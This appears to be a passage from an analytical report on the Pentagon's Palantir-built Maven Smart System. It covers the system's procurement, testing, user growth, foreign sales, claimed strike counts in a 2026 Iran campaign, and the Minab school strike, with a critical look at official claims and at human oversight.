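But a program of record does not have to work that way, and MSS has some protection because of how the Pentagon buys it. Stanley said in September that a license lets the vendor keep improving the software during the license period without a new purchase. Palantir can therefore change a screen or add a tool much as it would for a commercial customer, and the Pentagon gives up ownership in return for this flexibility.

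Approving new outside software is more likely to slow things down. Stanley said it could take 18 months to get from an open call for proposals to permission to run a product on Pentagon networks. MSS had this problem before it became a program of record, and Feinberg's decision to put the program and its security approvals under the same official may reduce the delay.

Only one of the 11 combatant commands publicly welcomed the change. A spokesperson for Northern Command and NORAD, which defend North America, told DefenseScoop that it would bring "long-term stability and dedicated resources" and expected no disruption. Transportation Command said it had no concerns. The other nine declined to comment on the change or referred questions to the Pentagon. They included Central Command, which was fighting the war and had the most to lose if the transition went badly. Two replies are too few to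 show whether the other commands also welcomed the change.

Probasco called the timeline "aggressive" for a program that had grown so much so quickly. Feinberg evidently saw a risk in the pace too, since he allowed Michael to delay any task that threatened users' access.

### One platform for everything

Dependence on Palantir raises a new concern once MSS becomes the basis of CJADC2. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that a platform that shows people what is happening is fundamentally different from one through which they command forces. The first might show a general that a bridge has been destroyed, while the second would also carry the general's order to send a brigade by another road. If the first fails, staff lose useful information, but if the second fails, they may be unable to give orders until they find another way to send them.

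The official thought that program-of-record status could, in theory, lead the military to use MSS for command. The 18th Airborne Corps had already done so in a limited way years before, when it used MSS to send orders to its artillery. The memo makes it more likely that the whole military will use MSS for command, and budget officials wrote that they wanted to put command-and-control software "onto a single pane of glass" within a year.

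Stanley said in September that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and that the department was adding supply, readiness and budget data. Once the Pentagon has shut down the old systems and retrained their users, a commander who is unhappy with MSS in 2030 cannot simply go back to them.

A single manager for CJADC2 might reduce this risk, because they would have the authority to insist on alternatives. But they could also decide that one platform was simpler and commit the department more firmly to Palantir.

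The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had found deeper problems with CJADC2 in April 2025. According to CSIS, the GAO reported that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the effort and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them. It also found that the military departments were duplicating one another's work, that restrictive rules kept them from sharing data, and that each knew too little about what the others had learned from their experiments.

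Feinberg's memo addresses some of these problems. A single manager could stop two services from building the same tool, and a shared platform makes it easier to pass on what one unit has learned. But a new budget line doesn't change the rules on sharing data. If the owner of a radar feed isn't allowed to share it with another service, buying more licenses won't let MSS show it to that service's officers.

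The lack of goals is the more serious problem because the Pentagon now wants to spend much more. A concrete goal might be that any command can pass a target to any service's weapons within five minutes, even with a poor connection. Budget officials instead wrote that they wanted to move from "fragmented deployments to Joint enterprise tooling fully supported across all domains", which nobody could measure. In August, 16 months after the GAO's report, DefenseScoop asked how far CJADC2 had been integrated across the commands, and the Pentagon official who replied did not answer directly.

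### Testing and secrecy

Feinberg promised rigorous testing less than a year after Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth cut the office best placed to ensure it. That office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether major systems work in realistic conditions, independently of the people who build and buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about half of the office's staff, saying some of its work was redundant.

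MSS could still be tested despite the cuts, because the services have their own testers and a smaller office could prioritize an important program. But the published parts of the memo do not specify who will test MSS or what it must achieve to pass.

MSS would be hard to test even with a full staff. Testers would need to measure how often the detectors miss real targets and mark false ones, in snow and forest as well as desert. They would also have to check whether the language models summarise reports correctly, and whether tired officers notice errors in the summaries. Some of the results would be out of date once Palantir or NGA released a new version, so a single large test before delivery, of the kind that suits a radar, would not be enough.

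In the Overview Book, the Department of War gives a plausible answer to part of this by promising resources to evaluate its AI tools "in real time" and to drop models that perform badly. Continuous measurement is better suited to software that keeps changing. But if the program office decides what counts as bad performance, it will be judging its own work.

NGA's accreditation of image models is the closest thing to an established check. The memo does not appear to change that accreditation, which never covered the language models in MSS. Moving the whole system to CDAO gives one office the chance to test both kinds of model together, which would be an improvement if it happened.

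The public is unlikely to learn how the transition will work or whether it might disrupt operations. When DefenseScoop asked about this in the spring, the Pentagon refused to comment, citing operational security.

There is good reason to withhold detailed test results. If an enemy learned that the detectors failed to recognise trucks under a certain kind of netting, it would use more of that netting. But this risk is a poor reason to withhold the name of the program's director, whether the program met its deadline, or which office is responsible for testing it. The former senior defense official pointed out that Hegseth was posting videos of strikes on Iran at the same time. Stanley had also demonstrated MSS in public that March, in what the official called an "extended Palantir commercial".

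The official suspected that the rush had left "a lot of flaws" in the system's security but offered no evidence. Outsiders cannot tell whether the official was right because the Pentagon has stayed silent.

Members of Congress can see more than the public, including classified briefings, and Probasco thinks they would want more oversight of some questions MSS now raises. They also have unusual influence while they consider the budget request, which is several times larger than last year's budget. Before approving it, they can ask for test results, a user count, and the name of the person in charge.

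## Use across the combatant commands

The Maven Smart System (MSS) reached the combatant commands partly through Lieutenant General Erik Kurilla, who had championed it at the 18th Airborne Corps and kept using it when he took over Central Command in 2022. The software soon moved from exercises to real strikes.

### From one command to 11

Central Command's use of Maven changed after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Iran-backed militias began attacking US troops in Iraq and Syria, and the Houthi movement in Yemen fired on ships in the Red Sea. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that Maven's object detectors had helped narrow down targets for air strikes on 2 February, when US aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Moore said the detectors had also helped find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red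 Sea, several of which US forces destroyed.

Moore claimed less for the software than officials do now. Moore said that a person checked the result of every step involving AI, and that software that proposed weapons and plans of attack had often done worse than human planners in a test. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that by 2026 senior officials were saying the Pentagon relied on MSS to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. The recommendations may have improved in the meantime, but nobody has published a test that shows it.

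The five commands in the May 2024 contract were Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation. Albon reported that Shannon Clark of Palantir told reporters users would range from analysts and operators in "some of the remote island chains across the world" to Pentagon leaders.

The other six commands are Africa, Southern, Space, Cyber, Strategic and Special Operations. The Pentagon does not seem to have published when they joined. In May 2025 Frank Whitworth said that NGA Maven was available to every command and service, but he was not talking about MSS. All 11 commands appear to have been using MSS by the time of Steve Feinberg's memo in March 2026, and Defense One reported in September that all of them did. That count would treat a command with a few dozen accounts the same as Central Command, which was using the software to fight a war.

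### What the commands use it for

MSS is best known for targeting, but it also has much more ordinary uses, such as tracking the military's own forces. Andrew Locke, who leads Palantir's enterprise work, told reporters in 2024 that the military had struggled to do this because the location data came from several sources. MSS puts the data on one map.

Cameron Stanley of CDAO told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that his office and European Command had turned MSS into a "Decision Advantage Environment". It replaces the command's older shared map of forces and events. Stanley called it "the gold standard" for collaboration across a headquarters, though his own office helped develop it. CDAO and the command were also developing AI agents to automate some of the command's processes.

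Transportation Command moves troops, fuel and equipment for the other commands. Its spokesperson told DefenseScoop that MSS is one of several tools the command uses to make decisions faster and stay connected while supporting several commanders at once. If a port closed, for example, a planner might want to see on one screen the ships due there, the units waiting for their cargo and the other ports within reach.

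Northern Command and NORAD use MSS to defend North America and want to use it more. Their spokesperson described the purpose as "AI-enabled command-and-control" but gave no example. A likely use is tracking an unidentified aircraft on the same map as the fighters that could intercept it.

The remaining commands have disclosed almost nothing. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, said only that it remained committed to using advanced technologies. Reporters have linked Claude to the capture of former Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, but CSIS notes that US forces accessed the model through an unspecified Palantir system, which may not have been MSS.

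Stanley wants to add more supply data. He said in September that the war with Iran had shown the need to plan operations using a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory. Later that month, he told a conference that the Pentagon was "really good" at the tactical uses of data but not at connecting its supply chains to them, Harper reported.

### The Marine Corps license

A Marine may use MSS at a combatant command's headquarters but lose access on returning to a home unit. The Marine Corps has made the most publicly known progress towards closing this gap.

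Until October 2026, the 2025 license that the U.S. Marine Corps had announced for "all Marines" covered only certain commands and organisations, and only on SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Marines could not use it for work on unclassified computers, such as arranging trucks.

The license that took effect on 1 October 2026 removed both limits. Marines at any level, including the reserves, can now get accounts on every network they have permission to use. An anonymous source told Vincent this meant "unfettered access" to the unclassified, secret and top secret versions. The headquarters of the main Marine combat forces still get their accounts through the combatant commands they serve, which shows how much the services' use of MSS has followed the commands' use.

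Marine leaders told each command to name someone to lead the work and to find that person's counterparts in the commands above and below. Two specialist teams, Task Force Maven and Project Dynamis, coordinate the effort. The accounts became available before the updated implementation plan, which the Marine Corps said it would publish separately. The Marine Corps did not disclose the price.

In June 2026 the Marine Corps replaced its manual process for filing situation reports, in which units tell their headquarters what is happening, with an application in MSS. This is a good use for the software because headquarters can put the information straight onto a map instead of having someone copy it from a document.

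About 5,500 Marines, roughly 3 percent of the 170,000 or so on active duty, used MSS in the month before a training summit in August 2026. Many Marines have no need for such a system, and the wider license had not yet begun, but given this figure, an announcement of access for "all Marines" is weak evidence of use.

### Counting the users

Palantir says the number of MSS users has doubled every six months for more than two years, according to CSIS. Officials have given enough figures to test this growth rate for the period since May 2025 and, less directly, for the year before.

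| Date | Users | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | About 5,000 | Implied by Whitworth's statement that users had more than quadrupled by May 2025 |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 | Implied by his statement that they had more than doubled by May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Over 20,000 | Whitworth |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | James Mazol |
| May 2026 | "Over 50 thousand" | Stanley |
| September 2026 | Over 100,000 | Mazol |

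The number of users grew by a factor of 2.5 from May 2025 to January 2026, a rate of almost exactly one doubling every six months. It then took about eight months to double again, so the average doubling time over the full 16 months was about seven months. At the rate Palantir claimed, there would have been about 127,000 users by September 2026, which is consistent with the reported "over 100,000". The company's claim is therefore roughly right, though growth may have slowed slightly in 2026.

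The main weakness in these calculations is the starting figure, because Whitworth was counting users of NGA Maven, according to Breaking Defense. If fewer than 20,000 of them were using MSS, then MSS has grown faster than calculated here.

Stanley's figure doesn't fit the others. At Palantir's rate, MSS would have had nearly 80,000 users when he testified in mid-May 2026. "Over 50 thousand" could describe 80,000, but it would be an odd understatement from an official promoting the system. If his count was up to date, MSS gained few users between January and his testimony, then doubled over the next four months or so. That would be hard to reconcile with Mazol's explanation that the war set off the growth, because the heaviest bombing ended in early April.

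In a passage about the war, Stanley also told Congress that the number of users had increased fourfold. If he meant since the war began, MSS would have had only about 13,000 users in February, roughly a quarter of the number Mazol reported for January. He may instead have been using an old count and measuring the increase from early 2025, which would fit the other figures fairly well.

### NATO and Poland

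Palantir's foreign sales have followed the same route, from a military headquarters to a national force. NATO signed for its own version of Maven in spring 2025. The system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, with security approval for classified networks. Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, quotes Colonel Arnel David, the American project lead, as saying that NATO owns the system and keeps its data on its own servers. It supports models from the French company Mistral and the US company Meta, so it does not rely only on the American laboratories that supply the Pentagon. Poland followed in November 2026 with a five-year contract worth $300 million, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026). The Polish version will be called Saturn, and the deal is the first concrete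 result of talks that began in 2023, as Jones (2026) reports in *Poland signs AI deal with ‘controversial’ US tech firm Palantir*. The contract averages $60 million a year, a substantial sum for one country, but the published price does not show how many accounts it covers.

### How many targets in Iran?

The US and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon calls the US campaign Operation Epic Fury, and the number of targets it hit has become the main public argument for MSS.

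CSIS writes that the United States used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but does not name the official who supplied the number. Terrill reports that defense officials have said they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. The Washington Post (2026) put the total at 5,500 by 11 March. Stanley gave the largest figure, saying in September that US forces had reached 13,000 in 38 days.

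| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 96 hours | Over 2,000 | 500 |
| To 11 March (12 days) | 5,500 | About 460 |
| First 38 days | 13,000 | About 340 |

The first day was exceptional, probably because planners had prepared many of those strikes in advance. The later average of 340 a day is better evidence of the pace US forces could sustain, although it also depended on how many aircraft and missiles they had and how many targets remained.

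None of these figures shows how much MSS contributed. Stanley told Congress that MSS and another data product, the War Data Platform, had "enabled" the strikes. That could mean that a detector spotted a launcher an hour before the strike, or that MSS merely mapped a bunker analysts had known about for ten years. The Decoder goes much further, writing that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It seems to have taken the number of targets struck with MSS's help and reported it as the number suggested by Claude, one component of MSS.

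The Pentagon has not published the figures needed to establish Maven's share: how many targets its detectors found first, how many MSS only ranked or passed on, and how many US forces could have hit in the same time with their older systems. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS, but gives no earlier campaign for comparison. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that people who watched Stanley's demonstration of the software wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

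The totals are also a poor measure of success, because MSS can help an officer hit 340 targets a day without helping anyone decide whether hitting them will end the war. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking US forces and tankers in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

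### Days, weeks, hours and seconds

Stanley gave Congress two different figures for the time MSS saves. He first said that MSS and the War Data Platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and then that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen "from weeks to hours".

One claim is that the time needed fell from two weeks to six hours, which would make the work 56 times as fast. The other is that it fell from two days to 20 seconds, which would make it more than 8,000 times as fast. Both could be true if they refer to different tasks. Synchronising targets means deciding which forces will attack what and when, so that two aircraft don't bomb the same building and each has enough fuel to reach its target. That could plausibly take weeks by email and hours on a shared system.

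The figure in seconds probably describes a single step, such as the 18th Airborne Corps's "digital target pass". The whole process must take longer, because nobody can examine an image, check for civilians and obtain a commander's approval in a few seconds.

In September Stanley offered a third comparison, saying that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now receive them in minutes with possible targets already marked. This is the easiest of the three to believe because it concerns the delivery of data, not the decisions people make with it.

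### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent.

The building had once belonged to the military base next to it, which US forces were attacking. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that, according to a preliminary military investigation, Central Command officers had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency's database still listed the building as a military site, although it had been a school since at least 2016, according to the news aggregator Particle News, which summarized CNN's reporting.

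Later reports describe several missed chances to correct the error:

- An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and written a note, but it sat in a tool with no connection to the target database. The Decoder attributes this to the Los Angeles Times.
- Analysts failed to spot signs of the school in satellite images, including a brightly painted wall that separated it from the base. Newser relays this account from Semafor, whose sources blamed human mistakes and not AI.
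- Officials ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again for the sake of "expediency", even though the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts. This comes from three sources who spoke to CNN, as relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

These accounts are compatible, but all rely on leaks from an unpublished investigation, and some of the sources may have wanted to protect their own offices. None of the accounts names the target-development platform, so it is unclear whether MSS displayed the alerts.

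O'Connor writes that media reports also blamed an over-reliance on AI, though each of the specific failures above could have happened without it. An image detector would not have helped much, because a former barracks can look like a barracks from above, and a map can mark a school as a place to avoid only if someone has recorded it as one. But MSS is supposed to bring scattered information together, and it apparently did not show the analyst's note beside the building, where a targeting officer needed to see it. The cause may have been an unconnected database rather than a fault in Palantir's code.

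Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This is consistent with the published reports, but the investigators' findings remain secret, so the lack of public evidence does not rule out a software fault.

The Pentagon was reportedly using Claude in MSS at the time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. His ignorance is believable, since Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Without that access, neither Anthropic nor the public can tell whether Claude summarised the faulty record for someone or was not involved.

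The independent investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that further delays were necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. But by early July the Pentagon had still not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency, the source of the outdated data, to take part. The Associated Press (2026) found that month that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, even though the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school.

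On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings from the probe of the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg story that advisers to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The report had been almost finished for months. The Pentagon still had not released it by 26 November.

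### Does speed weaken human checking?

Feldstein told O'Connor that officers have very little time to review the intelligence on each target, so "mistakes will be made". He also worries that a single design flaw can cause many errors, because software now does so much of the work of combining intelligence. For example, a program that drops the date from every old record would mislead everyone who relied on it.

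Officials reply that people remain in charge. Cooper said in March that AI tools help leaders "cut through the noise" and make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react. He also insisted that humans had approved the strike on the school, according to Particle News. A reasonable argument for this view is that if software finds the records and puts them on one screen, an officer can spend more of the available time thinking about them.

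The number of strikes alone does not show how carefully people checked the targets. Giving each of the first day's 1,000 targets ten minutes of one person's attention would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts, which Central Command could easily have supplied. Ten minutes is enough to compare a box with an image, but probably not to search old notes for signs that a building had changed hands. The outcome depends on whether commanders use the time software saves to check more carefully or to approve more targets.

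The Minab strike complicates both sides' arguments. The site was fixed and was struck on the first day, so it was probably on a target list before the war, and staff would have had much longer than ten minutes to examine it. The speed of MSS would not explain why nobody corrected a record that had been wrong for about ten years. But if officials skipped checks for "expediency", pressure to approve targets quickly did matter, whichever software they used. Human approval, which Cooper offered as reassurance, also did not prevent the mistake.

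Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. Faster tools arguably raise that standard, because skipping a check is harder to excuse when it takes a minute instead of a day.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, thinks the argument over humans and machines misses the larger risk. Civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", he told O'Connor, and AI that copies existing tasks can speed up those errors. He wants militaries to assess what happened after each strike and ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, which they rarely do. MSS might, for instance, withhold a building's coordinates until someone had compared the record with a recent image. Officials reportedly ignored alerts, so a warning that people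 can dismiss may not be enough.

MSS also processes too much text for its users to check a language model's summaries against all of it. Officials put the volume at about six million pages a day, according to Terrill. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* therefore stresses that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations.

### Training, computing and networks

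That skill is hard to teach quickly, and the Army has struggled to keep up with demand even for basic instruction. Mike Clowser, who leads its training plan for MSS, said the system was "being fielded so fast" that the Army needed to deliver training as quickly as possible, according to Stenson. In late February 2026, just before the war began, instructors were spending a week learning to teach the system.

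The Army planned a standard eight-hour course for soldiers who operate MSS, and another for people who build small applications in it. It also intended to add the system to the main course at its staff college, so that officers would know how to use it before joining their next headquarters. Eight hours should be enough to learn the menus, but it leaves little time to practise with difficult cases such as snow-covered tanks, stale records and confidently worded but wrong summaries. Soldiers who have seen only a smooth demonstration may trust the software too much.

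Secure computing capacity also limits use across the commands. Stanley told Congress that AI Arsenal, the planned network of government data centers, would have sites of three sizes. The largest, drawing at least 100 megawatts of power, would train big models on secret data. Regional centers of at least 10 megawatts would adapt those models to local needs, such as the equipment found in the Pacific or the dialects spoken in the Middle East. The smallest would be units of up to one megawatt that could go on trucks or ships.

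The war showed why the location of data centers matters as well as their capacity. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles struck commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. A command that relied on one distant center could lose MSS if an enemy hit the building or cut the link to it.

His office has been installing small local computers, called edge nodes, with forward units in Central Command's region. These share tactical data with MSS, and four more were on the way in May. The planned mobile units are meant to go further, analysing drone video and signals even when completely cut off. A disconnected unit, however, would have only the data it already held or could collect itself. If another headquarters learned meanwhile that a building had become a school, the unit would not receive the warning until it reconnected.
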